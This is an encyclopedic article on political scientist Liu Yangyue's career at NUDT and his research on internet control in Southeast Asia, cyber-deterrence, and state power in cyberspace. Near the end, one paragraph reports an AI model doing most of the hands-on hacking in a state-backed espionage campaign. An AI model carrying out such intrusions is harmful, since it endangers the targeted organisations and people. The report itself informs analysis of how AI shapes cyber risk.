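# Liu Yangyue's Career and Research on Cyberspace and Autonomous Weapons

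## Education, university posts and academic exchanges

Liu Yangyue (刘杨钺) is a Chinese political scientist who writes about internet politics, conflict between states in cyberspace, and arms control for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. He earned his doctorate in Hong Kong, and all his recorded posts since then have been at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, Hunan. His main works are a 2014 book on why Southeast Asian governments control the internet, a 2017 article on state power in cyberspace, a short 2019 chapter on artificial intelligence and cyber-deterrence, and an article on whether states can agree to limit autonomous weapons.

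Most public information about Liu's career comes from author notes a few lines long. These notes need careful reading because other authors share his romanised name and his university was reorganised while he worked there.

### The university

NUDT trains military personnel and does defence research. It reports directly to the Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese armed forces, according to its prospectus for doctoral applicants, *2026年博士研究生招生简章* (2025). It began in Harbin in 1953 as an engineering institute of the People's Liberation Army, later moved to Changsha, and took the NUDT name in 1978. It is the only military institution in Project 985, a state programme to build up China's leading universities.

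The Commission rebuilt NUDT in 2017. China Youth Daily's *国防科技大学校长调整* (2026), which draws on the university's website, lists the institutions that formed the new university: the old NUDT, four other military colleges (for international relations, defence information, communications, and electronic engineering), the meteorology and oceanography college of another military university, and a research institute from the Commission's Equipment Development Department. The college of international relations is the most relevant here because it covers Liu's field.

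Engineers lead the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). The current president, Major General Lei Yongjun, works on the structure of solid rocket motors, and his predecessor is a member of the information technology division of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Liu, a specialist in Southeast Asian politics, is a slightly unusual fit, though NUDT did have a school of humanities and social sciences he could join.

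### The doctorate

City University of Hong Kong awarded Liu his PhD on 15 February 2013. His thesis, *Competitive political regime and internet control*, compared Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. He studied in the Department of Asian and International Studies under William Case. In the acknowledgements to the book based on the thesis, Liu credits Case with bringing him into the field and recalls their occasional debates over concepts and theory. Graeme Lang and Jonathan London, also at City University, read his annual reports. David Zweig, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, supported his studies at several stages.

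Liu may have published an article before finishing his thesis. *Crafting a Democratic Enclave on the Cyberspace* (2011), published in the *Journal of Current Southeast Asian Affairs* under the name Yangyue Liu, compares the internet in Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. He is probably the author, because the thesis covers two of those countries and a similar theme, but the journal's abstract page lists no affiliation to confirm this.

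None of the author notes mentions a bachelor's or master's degree, so his education before Hong Kong is a blank.

### Posts at NUDT

Liu was at NUDT by June 2014, when his book *Competitive Political Regime and Internet Control* appeared; in its acknowledgements he calls the university "my new institution". His exact starting date is unknown. The publisher's note to the book lists him as a lecturer, and the author note to his 2017 article on cyberspace lists him as an associate professor, so he was promoted between the two publications.

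Three more notes on Liu add some detail. One is in Saalman's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a volume of East Asian essays from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Another is *Liu Yangyue*, a one-sentence biography on SIPRI's website. The third accompanies his article *Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Global Security Governance*.

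| Date of note | Post at NUDT | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Lecturer, School of Humanities and Social Sciences; research fellow, Center of International Studies and Group of Cultural Security Studies | Publisher's note to the book |
| 2017 | Associate professor; part-time researcher at the international studies centre | Author note to the cyberspace article |
| October 2019 | Associate professor, College of Humanities and Social Sciences; research fellow, College of International Studies and Cultural Security Studies Group | Saalman |
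| Undated | Associate professor, College of Humanities and Social Sciences | SIPRI website |
| Undated | Associate professor, School of Arts and Sciences | Author note to the autonomous weapons article |

"School" and "College" are probably just two translations of the same Chinese word, 学院. The change from Humanities and Social Sciences to Arts and Sciences is harder to explain away. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun's *自主武器如何变革未来战争* (2019), a review of Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, lists Long, then a master's student at NUDT, under Arts and Sciences (文理学院). NUDT was therefore already using that name in the same year that another publication listed Liu in a college of humanities.

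The university may have renamed or merged the college, leaving SIPRI's biography of Liu out of date. The 2019 volume lists the same research interests as the 2014 publisher's note (internet politics, Asian politics and international relations), so someone may have updated only his rank. But Liu could also have moved between colleges, and no source confirms either explanation.

Liu's research fellowship was listed at a "Center" of International Studies in 2014 and still at a centre in the 2017 author note, but at a "College" in the 2019 volume. NUDT absorbed a college of international relations between 2014 and 2019, so the new wording might reflect the merger, or it might equally be a translation error.

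Liu's most recent dated biography is from October 2019. The SIPRI web page gives the same rank and college as the 2019 volume and may not have been updated for years, so it is poor evidence of where he works in 2026. It is unclear whether he has since become a full professor or left NUDT.

### Talks, a forum and a workshop

While working on the book, Liu presented material from it at City University, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shue Yan University in Hong Kong and Massey University in New Zealand. He gives no dates for these talks. On 2 and 3 July 2016 he took part in a youth forum on global issues in Shanghai. In Chinese academia, such forums are usually for younger scholars.

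His best-documented contact with foreign specialists came through SIPRI, an independent institute that studies armaments and arms control. On 6 and 7 September 2018, SIPRI and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations held a workshop in Beijing on how machine learning and autonomy affect nuclear risk in East Asia. SIPRI counted more than 35 participants from China, India, Japan, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, including diplomats, lawyers, soldiers and engineers. They gave presentations and then split into groups to work through crisis scenarios.

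SIPRI's report on the event does not name Liu, but he wrote the third chapter of the volume that followed. Saalman, the volume's editor, thanks the experts who took part in the workshop and agreed to contribute, and says the essays are mostly developed versions of the talks given there. Liu therefore very likely attended, and it is fairly likely that he spoke.

### The chapter on cyber-deterrence

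In a four-page chapter, Liu examines whether machine learning makes cyberattacks easier or harder to deter. A state can deter attacks either by defending itself so well that they are not worth the effort (deterrence by denial) or by credibly threatening to hit back (deterrence by punishment). The threat only works if the victim can find out who attacked, which specialists call the problem of attribution.

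In Liu's account, machine learning helps both attackers and defenders. A system that has learned from past attacks can respond to similar new ones, while older security tools struggle to keep up with malware that changes quickly. For attackers, machine learning saves labour. His example is spear-phishing, in which an attacker tricks a particular person or organisation into giving away confidential information. Doing this well takes a lot of research on each target, so an attacker can rarely go after many at once unless software does the research. Machine learning may also help investigators, for instance by detecting fragments of code that resemble the structure of known malware.

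Liu concedes that scholars disagree about whether deterrence is meaningful in cyberspace, and he adopts a modest version of it in which some actors and some kinds of attack cannot be deterred. He thinks deterrence is most likely to work against attacks with severe consequences and a strategic purpose, which usually only states plan. Limiting deterrence to these attacks also makes attribution less of a problem. For example, Stuxnet, the computer worm that hit Iranian nuclear facilities, required so much intelligence and technical skill that few actors could have created it.

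The weak point is the assumption that a big attack needs a big organisation, which Liu himself questions. At present a strategic cyberattack takes preparation, coordination and rehearsal, a stock of software flaws that nobody else has discovered, and good information about the target's defences. If automated programs could find the flaws, avoid detection and redesign the operation as they learned about the target, a small group could do what only a state can do now. The sophistication of an attack would then no longer be evidence that a government was responsible, and Liu thinks that language and similarity to past operations might also stop being reliable clues. This possibility is in tension with his earlier hope that algorithms will identify attackers by matching code, and he does not try to work out which effect is larger.

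He raises two further difficulties. The first is that attackers can feed misleading data to a defensive model or find ways around it, so a defence that relies on machine learning may offer more points of attack than one that doesn't. He cites a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which warned that researchers had paid this problem relatively little attention. The second difficulty is political. A defensive model needs a great deal of data, whether it learns from known threats or looks for departures from normal behaviour. States will want to pool this data with their partners, and Liu expects this to tighten alliances, sharpen antagonism between blocs and make a global agreement on cybersecurity norms less likely.

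The chapter just before his, by Li Xiang of the China Shipbuilding Information Center, is more hopeful. Li argues that AI suits defence better than offence, because a complex attack depends more on human planning, while stopping one depends more on speed and data processing. In Li's account, stability suffers when only one power has the advantage, but the two can deter each other if its rival catches up. Liu's small groups would upset this balance, because deterrence between two governments does not deter a third party who can do comparable damage, and the governments may be unable to tell that a third party was responsible.

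Neither author offers much evidence. Liu's only real case is Stuxnet, which predates the techniques he discusses, so his chapter, a workshop paper, is best read as a set of hypotheses. He concludes that the net effect on deterrence is unclear and calls for more dialogue among AI researchers, strategists and policymakers.

### Research money and the question of who is speaking

City University and its Department of Asian and International Studies paid for the fieldwork behind the 2014 book, and the two NUDT research groups Liu belonged to supported its publication. He declares military research funding in the 2017 article.

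That declaration is evidence that a military funder considered Liu's subject worth paying for and that he works inside the military research system. It is not evidence that the funder chose his conclusions or that the armed forces have adopted them. Scholars everywhere acknowledge their grants, and receiving one does not make them spokesmen for the funder. The declaration therefore does not establish that Liu speaks for the Chinese military, even though NUDT is under the Central Military Commission.

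Liu's employer belongs to the armed forces, as did at least one of his funders, so he has obvious reasons to stay within official policy. He also writes openly with Chinese interests in mind. In the abstract of the autonomous weapons article, he recommends that China take a more positive part in making norms while protecting its strategic interests. A funding acknowledgement cannot show how far his position shapes his arguments.

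The SIPRI chapter has a footnote stating that the views are the author's own and do not necessarily reflect those of any organisation he is affiliated with. This is weak evidence of independence, since Li's chapter and the editor's own have nearly identical footnotes. The biographies at the back of Saalman's volume are a little more informative, as they include the rank of Arie Koichi, a Japanese contributor and lieutenant colonel, but list only academic titles for Liu. Liu may be a civilian employee, or he may hold a rank that his entry leaves out.

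## Why governments control the internet: the study of Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia

In his doctoral thesis and the 2014 book that grew out of it, Liu tries to explain why some governments restrict political activity on the internet more than others do. Many earlier studies treated censorship as a natural response of authoritarian governments, which implies that a more democratic country will have a freer internet. Liu thinks this is true of full democracies and closed dictatorships, but not of the countries in between. He argues that internet control in those countries depends more on how seriously online dissent threatens the government and how well online groups can resist censorship. His 2014 *Pacific Review* article, *Transgressiveness, civil society and Internet control in Southeast Asia*, also applies this model to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

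### The puzzle

Liu began by comparing scores for internet freedom with scores for democracy. The internet scores came from a 2011 report by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, which rated 37 countries from 0 (freest) to 100 (least free). He measured democracy with two indices from 2010, the Economist Intelligence Unit's and Polity IV. More democratic countries tended to have a freer internet, but the two scores matched less closely among countries in the middle of the democracy scale. Pakistan, Russia, Georgia and Kenya all scored between 4 and 5 out of 10 for democracy on the Economist's index, yet their internet scores were 55, 52, 35 and 32.

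Liu calls the countries in this middle range "competitive" political regimes. They hold elections that the opposition really contests, though some are authoritarian in other ways. (In the thesis abstract, the term also covers liberal democracies, but the book excludes them.) Six Southeast Asian countries qualify: Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand.

Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia fit the usual view worst. Malaysia was the least democratic of the three. The Barisan Nasional coalition governed it from 1957 to 2018 and stayed in power partly by manipulating electoral districts and prosecuting opposition leaders, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025). Yet Malaysia had the best internet score of the three, 41, compared with 46 for Indonesia, then the most democratic state in the region, and 61 for Thailand. The OpenNet Initiative, a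 research project that tested which websites governments blocked, found selective political blocking in Indonesia and Thailand but none in Malaysia.

Thailand is clearly an anomaly here. Indonesia is a less convincing one, because its score differs from Malaysia's by only five points on a 100-point scale, and a few judgement calls by the scorers could account for that.

### What counts as internet control

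Liu sorts the methods of control into four groups:

- **Censoring content.** Governments filter or block websites, and attackers can also knock a site offline by flooding it with traffic. This happened to Malaysian news sites before a state election in April 2011, though nobody traced the attack to the government.
- **Using the law.** Thailand prosecutes people who insult the royal family online.
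- **Commanding infrastructure.** Burma's rulers shut down the country's internet connection in 2007.
- **Inducing self-censorship.** Singapore's government, on one scholar's account that Liu cites, has tried to create a culture in which users censor themselves. Liu also puts propaganda and paid commentators in this group.

He judges the overall level of control by how often and on what scale a government uses these methods. The definition is broad enough to include governments that intimidate bloggers but don't block websites. However, a single overall level can hide large differences in method, which matters in Malaysia's case.

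### The model: motive and restraint

Liu treats internet control as a form of political repression, so he borrows from research on why governments repress people. One of the best-supported findings in that research is that governments use repression when they face a threat. He also cites Davenport and Armstrong, who found in 2004 that democracy reduces repression only above a certain level. Below that level, the type of regime made no difference.

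Liu measures threat by "online transgressiveness", meaning how far online dissent crosses the government's limits on political activity. The measure has two parts. The first is whether the dissent brings in previously inactive people and uses new tactics. The second is whether the dissenters want to change the political system or only to challenge a particular politician or institution. A new network of bloggers demanding a different constitution would rank high on both, while an established party complaining about a minister would rank low.

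Liu argues that transgressiveness is distinct from regime type, even though democracies give people less reason to rebel, because the relationship between the two is not linear. He cites research by Regan and Henderson, which found that semi-democracies face more serious threats than either democracies or dictatorships.

"Online civil society capacity" is the ability of bloggers, online media and online movements to act together to resist censorship. A united group can publicise what the government is doing, organise protests and find allies in the press and the opposition, which makes censorship politically damaging for the government. If they are divided, some of them may want the censorship, and the government can claim public support for it.

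Liu developed indicators for both factors, with a measurement scheme in an appendix, and reported the results as grades such as "moderate" or "high". These grades make the cases easy to compare but depend a good deal on judgement.

In the model, a country's history and institutions shape how much dissent appears online and how well organised it is. As the dissent becomes more transgressive, the government has more reason to control the internet. It then weighs the threat against the political damage it would suffer by acting, which is greater when civil society is cohesive. Heavy control should therefore appear where the threat is high and civil society is weak.

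### The three countries

| | Malaysia | Thailand | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | Competitive authoritarian | Unstable electoral democracy | Electoral democracy |
| Online transgressiveness | Moderate to high | High | Moderate |
| Online civil society | Cohesive | Fragmented | Moderate capacity |
| Internet control | Low to medium | Extensive | Moderate |
| Freedom House score, 2011 (0 = freest) | 41 | 61 | 46 |

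In 1994, Malaysia became the first country in Southeast Asia to offer the public internet access. Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad wanted to build an Asian Silicon Valley, and his government promised not to censor the internet. Lim (2019), in *Disciplining Dissent*, lists the Reformasi protests of the late 1990s and early 2000s, in both Malaysia and Indonesia, among the early movements that used the internet. In the 2008 election, the opposition campaigned online so effectively that Mahathir's successor, Abdullah Badawi, admitted that his coalition had "lost the Internet war". The information ministry then considered a national filter.

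So the government had a motive for heavier control, and Liu credits a cohesive online civil society, working with opposition parties, with preventing it. Cheong's *Making (internet) space for the 'opposition playground' in Malaysia* also links activists' use of the internet to the opposition's rise. But Mahathir's promise suggests another explanation, that the government wanted a technology industry and thought censorship would put it at risk. Liu did briefly test whether dependence on foreign investment explains internet control, and found it much less decisive than his own two factors.

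How far Malaysia held back is debatable. In *Internet Enemies 2011*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders described news sites and blogs flourishing while the government restricted or suspended four opposition newspapers, which fits Liu's account. But according to OpenNet Initiative's *Malaysia*, after the 2008 election the government used every means of control against online dissidents short of a technical filter. It may have held back mostly on filtering.

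New Mandala's *Southeast Asian cyberspace*, a later regional comparison, casts doubt on part of Liu's puzzle. It groups Malaysia with Vietnam and Myanmar as states that crack down on online dissidents, and finds that Indonesia and Thailand concentrate on social matters, especially pornography, though Thailand also pursues dissidents to some extent. Liu is interested specifically in political control, and if only political cases count, Malaysia might rank above Indonesia for internet control, and that part of the puzzle would disappear.

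Thailand is the clearest fit, with high transgressiveness, a fragmented civil society and extensive control. Sriyai (2024) explains in *How Means for Digital Repression in Southeast Asia Have Unfolded* that Thais who criticise the government online risk charges under a 2007 computer crime law, and those who criticise the royal family can also face a lèse-majesté charge. Such laws plausibly illustrate what Liu says about divided societies, because citizens who revere the monarchy may welcome the prosecutions.

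Indonesia rates as moderate on transgressiveness, capacity and control. This is consistent with the model but is only a weak test of it, since many other theories would also predict moderate control in a country that is moderate on the other two measures.

### How well the evidence supports the model

Liu did fieldwork in all three countries and held semi-structured interviews with 40 people: 15 in Thailand, 14 in Malaysia and 11 in Indonesia. They included officials, politicians, media practitioners, academics and activists. He checked their answers against press reports and government publications. Studying countries in one region let him roughly control for some differences in culture, geography and history.

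Three countries are still very few for a model with two causes. Thailand had both a higher threat and a weaker civil society than Malaysia, so comparing them cannot show which factor mattered. The same goes for Thailand and Indonesia. Comparing Malaysia with Indonesia is more useful, because Malaysia faced the greater threat yet had less control, so something must have restrained its government. Much of the case for civil society therefore rests on these two countries, which are five points apart.

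Liu also picked these countries because regime type failed to predict their internet policies. That is a reasonable way to look for a new explanation, but it can't show how often the old one fails. He partly makes up for this with a chapter on Cambodia, Singapore and the Philippines, where he concludes that his model also works. The chapter is based mainly on published research and reports by non-governmental organisations. But by his own account, regime type also predicts the level of control in those three countries, so they give little reason to prefer his model. He tested internet penetration and the media environment as rival explanations and found both much less decisive.

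A harder problem is that control may itself weaken civil society. Governments across the region have used laws on online content to block, fine or jail critics, and Asia Centre's *Online Content Regulation in the Asia-Pacific* (2024) describes significant effects on civil society groups. APC, a network that campaigns on internet rights, reports that Malaysian civil society was relatively free online at first but later faced surveillance and censored itself more. Thai groups might likewise be fragmented partly because the state has prosecuted so many of their members. Liu rightly traces how each country's controls developed over time, but separating cause from effect would require measuring civil society repeatedly, before and after each new restriction.

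His two factors also overlap. A network of bloggers that can organise against censorship can also organise against the government, which makes it more threatening. In Malaysia, the same alliance of activists and opposition parties helped take votes from the ruling coalition and, on Liu's account, kept the internet fairly open. The model doesn't make clear when a strong civil society will deter a government from censorship and when it will frighten the government into a crackdown.

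Liu leaves out fully authoritarian states, including China, Vietnam and Myanmar. He says other scholars had already studied them heavily, which is true, and his question was about regimes between democracy and full authoritarianism. The book therefore cannot explain censorship in China, where he works, or show whether civil society restrains a government that faces no competitive elections.

### Later research

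Published reviews of the book are hard to find, so later work on the same questions is a better way to judge whether its argument has held up.

Sriyai's study is the closest to a regional follow-up. It uses expert ratings of Southeast Asian countries from 2010 to 2023 and finds no clear divide between types of regime in their capacity to filter the internet, shut it down or monitor social media. Sriyai suggests that governments build this capacity when they fear for their survival, then weigh costs and benefits before using it. This is close to Liu's reasoning, but Sriyai's finding concerns governments' capacity for control, not their use of it. Sriyai also stresses largely economic costs, such as an estimated $23.7 million in lost output from a one-day shutdown in Indonesia, whereas Liu stresses political resistance. Sriyai concedes that need is a catch-all explanation and that the experts'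 ratings may be biased.

Evidence from other countries also supports the link between threat and control. Egypt, Pakistan, Russia, Turkey and Venezuela had the steepest declines in internet freedom over 15 years, and Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) attributes these declines to governments responding to challenges to their rule, particularly protests and elections. In Kenya, one of the middling countries in Liu's original comparison, the government shut down the internet for about seven hours during protests in June 2024, the first such shutdown reported there.

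Bangladesh is harder to reconcile with the claim that regime type matters little. Its government cut mobile internet access for 11 days during the uprising of July 2024, as Liu would expect. But after the uprising removed that government, Bangladesh improved more than any other country in the index two years in a row. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, also points to steady gains in the Gambia since its own repressive leader lost power. It seems to matter quite a lot who governs a country, even if its place on a democracy index matters little.

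Liu's three countries ranked in the same order for internet freedom in 2024 as in 2011. Freedom House has since reversed its scale so that 100 is freest, and in 2024 Malaysia scored 60, Indonesia 49 and Thailand 39 (The Diplomat, 2024). On the same scale, their 2011 scores would be 59, 54 and 39. This stable ranking supports Liu's argument less than it seems to, because the regimes changed. The Thai army seized power less than two weeks before the book came out, and Malaysian voters removed their ruling coalition in 2018. Regime type now better explains why Malaysia's internet is freer than Thailand's.

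Governments also use the internet in ways that a model of threat and resistance partly misses. *Corrupting the Cybercommons*, an article on social media in mixed and autocratic regimes, describes rulers who use these platforms to mobilise their supporters, steer public discussion and learn what people privately think. Liu counts paid commentators as a form of control, but he treats online civil society mainly as a check on the government. A government that many people online sincerely support may need less censorship.

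Some newer restrictions have little to do with dissent. In March 2026 Indonesia banned under-16s from social media platforms it considers high-risk, and officials reported about 4.7 million deleted accounts by June. Vesteinsson finds that very different kinds of government are adopting age checks, usually citing child safety, and warns that the checks threaten online anonymity. Neither regime type nor transgressiveness explains such policies very well.

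Liu hoped that others would test his ideas on larger samples. He couldn't do so in 2011 because Freedom House's index covered only 37 countries. The index later grew to 72 countries, but the 2026 edition covers 38.

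## State power and conflict in cyberspace

Liu's book is about what governments do to their own citizens online, but he has also written about how states act toward each other there, mainly in three articles. These cover the return of state authority (2013, with Yang Yixin), cyber conflict and strategic stability (2016), and network technology and the international system (2017). All three describe states as having more power over cyberspace than many early internet writers expected, with strong states having the most.

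### Re-sovereignisation

Some of the internet's early engineers and scholars hoped that users would govern cyberspace themselves. In *Cyber Sovereignty at Its Boldest* (2020), Wang dates the end of that hope to the late 1990s, when the US government took control of the root servers, the machines at the top of the internet's address system. Governments of every kind then began to regulate the network, for reasons ranging from copyright to national security.

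Liu and Yang called this development 再主权化, or "re-sovereignisation", meaning the return of state authority over cyberspace. (Wang translates the word as "re-territorialization".) The "re-" is debatable because it implies that states had lost their authority and then recovered it. The cables, servers and companies were always inside some state's territory, so governments may have had the power all along and only later found reasons to use it.

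The Chinese government claimed "Internet sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper, but according to Wang, the idea became prominent in official language only in 2014, when Xi Jinping used the first World Internet Conference to ask other countries to respect it. Liu and Yang were therefore working with an idea that was already official policy but not yet prominent.

Wang cites their article as an example of Chinese scholarship that presents cyber sovereignty as a way to protect national security. The main alternative is multistakeholder governance, in which governments share decisions about the internet with companies, non-governmental bodies and individuals. Its defenders, including Sarah McKune and Shazeda Ahmed, warn that China's campaign for sovereignty could undermine transparency, accountability and human rights. Chinese critics reply that multistakeholder governance is less neutral than it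 looks. The US government doesn't directly regulate the domain-name system, but Wang observes that the companies and civil society groups with the technical knowledge to shape it still largely represent American interests.

Both sides have a point, and Wang reconciles them by asking how much control a state exercises, since even the freest countries exercise some. She finds China's control unusually strong because it extends to censoring what people say. Her finding is a useful check on the idea of re-sovereignisation. Even if Liu and Yang are right that state authority has returned everywhere, it does not follow that every use of it is justified.

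Feng Shuai's *主权原则及其竞争者* (2022), an article on sovereignty in digital space, also describes how a technical community tried to do without sovereignty and how the principle later returned. Feng attributes its return to unrestrained cyberattacks, a land grab by private capital and severe inequality online. He adds that this has not settled what the rules should be, because the major powers now promote competing versions of digital sovereignty.

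### Which states attack

In 2014 Liu and Du Yanyun, a colleague at NUDT, published an article in *Guofang Keji*, an NUDT journal, about competition between China and the United States in cyberspace. Dossi's *On the Asymmetric Advantages of Cyberwarfare*, a study of how the journal's contributors think about cyberwar, quotes Liu and Du's description of America's "life-and-death power" and their judgement that China was "on the whole in a weak position". They acknowledged Chinese progress in areas such as supercomputers, but did not think it had closed the gap.

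Liu's 2016 article addresses a long-running argument about whether cyberattacks are a weapon of the weak. If they are, weaker states should attack more often, since they have few other ways to hurt a stronger rival. Liu found that strong and weak states are about equally likely to launch cyberattacks, but that deep, persistent attacks come mostly from the stronger side. Almost any government can deface a ministry's website or knock it offline for an afternoon, but getting far into a protected network and staying there takes resources that weaker states tend to lack.

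Any such count leaves out attacks that nobody discovers or can trace. Strong states are probably better at hiding their attacks, so more of theirs are likely to be missing. They may therefore attack more often than weak states, even though the recorded numbers are roughly equal. The same bias would make the finding about deep attacks an underestimate, so that finding is the safer of the two.

In 2016, Liu studied strategic stability, a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or enter an arms race. His findings seem fairly reassuring at first, because if weak states mostly carry out shallow attacks, they are unlikely to overturn the balance of power with a surprise attack, and strong states have less reason to fear one.

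The deep attacks are more worrying. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how hacking could escalate a crisis between the United States and China. An attacker has to break into the target's network and prepare before a serious cyberattack, and the victim can't easily tell this preparation from ordinary spying. A government that finds an intruder during a crisis might assume an attack is coming and use force. Scholars disagree about how likely this is, and some have found little evidence that cyber capabilities affect relations between states at all. But if Liu is right about who carries out deep intrusions, the weaker side would usually have to guess the intruder's purpose, and it would have more to lose by waiting.

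Having to guess an intruder's purpose is most dangerous when the network controls nuclear weapons, because spying on such a system could look like an attempt to disable it before a first strike. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu, Perkovich and colleagues, 2021) is a joint Chinese-American report on this problem ("C3" stands for command, control and communications).

Shen Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2018), at Fudan University in Shanghai, are more optimistic about stability. They think pessimists don't distinguish clearly enough between minor and major incidents and exaggerate the attacker's advantage. In their view, victims can often work out who attacked them, which largely settles whom to retaliate against, when and how. Liu is more cautious, and warned in his 2019 chapter on deterrence that machine learning might make the usual clues to an attacker's identity less reliable.

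### The international system online

The 2017 article is the broadest of the three. In it, Liu asks whether network technology has changed the international system's ordering principle, the kinds of actor in it, or the distribution of capabilities among them. These categories come from Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) explained the behaviour of states by the structure of the international system. Waltz held that the ordering principle was anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can make them obey.

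Liu argues that anarchy, shared governance and hierarchy coexist online. Examples of each are easy to find. No world police force can stop one government from hacking another, so relations between rivals are anarchic. Governments, engineers and companies share the management of domain names. Hierarchy exists wherever most countries depend on technology from a few. *Guofang Keji* has published complaints about this dependence. Dossi cites a 2014 warning that China's four biggest banks used equipment from the American company Cisco in their data centres, and a 2017 article compared installing security products on foreign platforms to building a tower on shifting sand.

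This describes the internet better than anarchy alone does, but it may not describe a change in the international system. Civil aviation and finance also combine shared rules with dependence on a few powerful countries. A follower of Waltz could say that the shared arrangements survive online because strong states find them useful, and that anarchy would return in a serious conflict. To answer this, Liu would need a case in which shared governance stopped a powerful state from doing something it badly wanted to do.

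Liu thinks states are still the dominant actors in cyberspace, although Edward Snowden and Anonymous have shown that people without an army can embarrass a powerful state. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked a large number of its secret documents in 2013. Anonymous, a loose network of activists, has attacked the websites of governments and companies.

But Snowden's documents are also some of the best evidence for Liu's side, because they revealed how much of the world's communication a single state could collect. Snowden ended up in Russia, dependent on another government's protection. Anonymous could attract attention and interrupt services, but it had far less staying power than an intelligence agency.

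Liu's conclusion is common among Chinese military writers. Dossi finds that *Guofang Keji* gives non-state actors a marginal role and mostly groups them with terrorists, religious extremists and separatists under "non-traditional security". Liu at least deals with the examples that count against his conclusion. But his comparison leaves out companies, which are probably a harder case than activists or leakers. A firm that runs a large part of the world's cloud computing has lasting power over the network, even if it must obey the laws of the countries where it operates.

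Liu uses Stuxnet to show that power in cyberspace remains concentrated, and he returns to the example in his 2019 chapter. The worm's designers had to get it into an isolated Iranian plant, where it changed the speed of centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. They needed software expertise, knowledge of industrial equipment, good intelligence on that plant and a chance to rehearse. Very few organisations have all of these.

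The argument works well for precise, physically destructive attacks on well-defended targets, but less well for damage in general. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals and businesses in many countries, and the American and British governments blamed North Korea, a poor state with little internet access. WannaCry spread with the help of a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The expertise behind the tool was therefore expensive, as Liu would expect, but the North Koreans didn't have to pay for it. However, they couldn't aim WannaCry, which spread more or less indiscriminately.

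### Does cyberspace favour the weak?

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, is the best-known advocate of the view that information technology spreads power to more actors. In *The Future of Power* (2011) and elsewhere, he argues that entering cyberspace costs little, so small states, criminal groups and even individuals can play significant roles there. But he doesn't expect states to disappear or power to become equal, and Shen and Jiang cite his point that the information revolution takes place within existing political and social structures. Liu could accept nearly all of this and still hold that states dominate, so the two differ mostly in emphasis.

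Lucas Kello's disagreement with Liu is more serious. In a 2013 article on what he calls the cyber revolution, Kello argues that cyber weapons can greatly harm a society without physically destroying anything, that attackers have the advantage over defenders, and that new kinds of actor can now threaten states. He suggests that the greatest disruption may come "not in the balance of power but in the balance of players". If he is right, Liu's evidence that strong states have the best weapons is only partly relevant, because a system can become much less stable even if its strongest members stay strong.

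Work by other Western scholars supports Liu's view. Jon Lindsay, who studied Stuxnet, stresses that significant cyberattacks are difficult, and Erik Gartzke argues that their effects are temporary unless the attacker follows up with conventional force. That would make cyberwar most attractive to capable states facing weaker opponents. Rebecca Slayton questions whether cyberspace as a whole favours attackers, and thinks the answer depends on the two adversaries involved.

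Dossi divides the Western debate into three questions: how hard it is to acquire cyber weapons, whether strong states are more vulnerable, and whether cyberattacks can achieve much on their own. Contributors to *Guofang Keji* partly agree with each side. They think the weapons are cheap to acquire and that advanced societies are more exposed because their power grids, banks and armies depend on networks. Yet they also think the United States gains the most, because its wealth and technology let it use those weapons far more effectively.

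Liu's 2017 argument differs from his colleagues' in emphasising how hard it is to carry out a serious attack. But it doesn't account for how much targets vary in vulnerability. Even if most states can't carry out such an attack on a guarded nuclear plant, they may be able to do so against a poorly maintained regional power company, and rich countries have many of these companies.

AI has also lowered the threshold for cyberattacks since Liu wrote. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had tested a model that could complete expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. A month earlier, Anthropic had described an espionage campaign in which its AI model did most of the hands-on hacking and people stepped in at only a few points. Liu raised the possibility of such a change in his 2019 chapter, but the comparison with these later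 cases is not his. Of the things Stuxnet required, AI most clearly reduces the need for expertise. Attackers would still struggle to get secret intelligence on a particular plant and a copy of its equipment to practise on. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, so the case shows that AI can make an already capable attacker more productive. It doesn't show that a small group could manage another Stuxnet, but Liu's argument from scarce expertise is clearly weaker than it was in 2017.

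### Elastic sovereignty

One of Liu's two proposals in the 2017 article is a "limited" or "elastic" form of sovereignty, under which a state would keep exclusive control where its core interests are at stake and accept shared jurisdiction elsewhere. If criminals in one country use a server in a second to defraud people in a third, none of the three governments can deal with the case properly alone, and none gives up much by sharing authority over it. Hardly any government, however, would let outsiders help run its military networks.

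This is a sensible compromise between absolute sovereignty and a multistakeholder model that many governments distrust. Similar ideas were circulating in Chinese military circles. In *Governing Cyberspace*, Rosenbach introduces a theory of cyber sovereignty by Hao Yeli, a retired Chinese major general who presented it in unofficial talks with American experts. Hao divides cyberspace into layers and insists on exclusive control mainly in the layer containing a country's political system, law and ideology.

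It is difficult to decide what counts as a core interest. If each state decides for itself, it can include whatever it doesn't want to share. Wang argues that Chinese officials treat political and ideological security as the foundation for all other internet activity. On that reading, online criticism of the government falls within the core, and elastic sovereignty would protect the kind of political censorship that Liu's 2014 book classed as repression. Two states' core interests can also conflict, for example if one wants to block a foreign news site and the other considers the free flow of information essential.

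An agreed list would help. States might start with what nearly all of them want to protect, such as military command systems, and what nearly all of them want to police together, such as fraud. That would leave political speech, which they disagree about most, unresolved.

### A common dialogue on new technologies

Liu also proposes a common international dialogue on how new technologies, including AI, affect security. He argues that arms control had stalled when states pursued it separately in each field (autonomous weapons have obstacles of their own).

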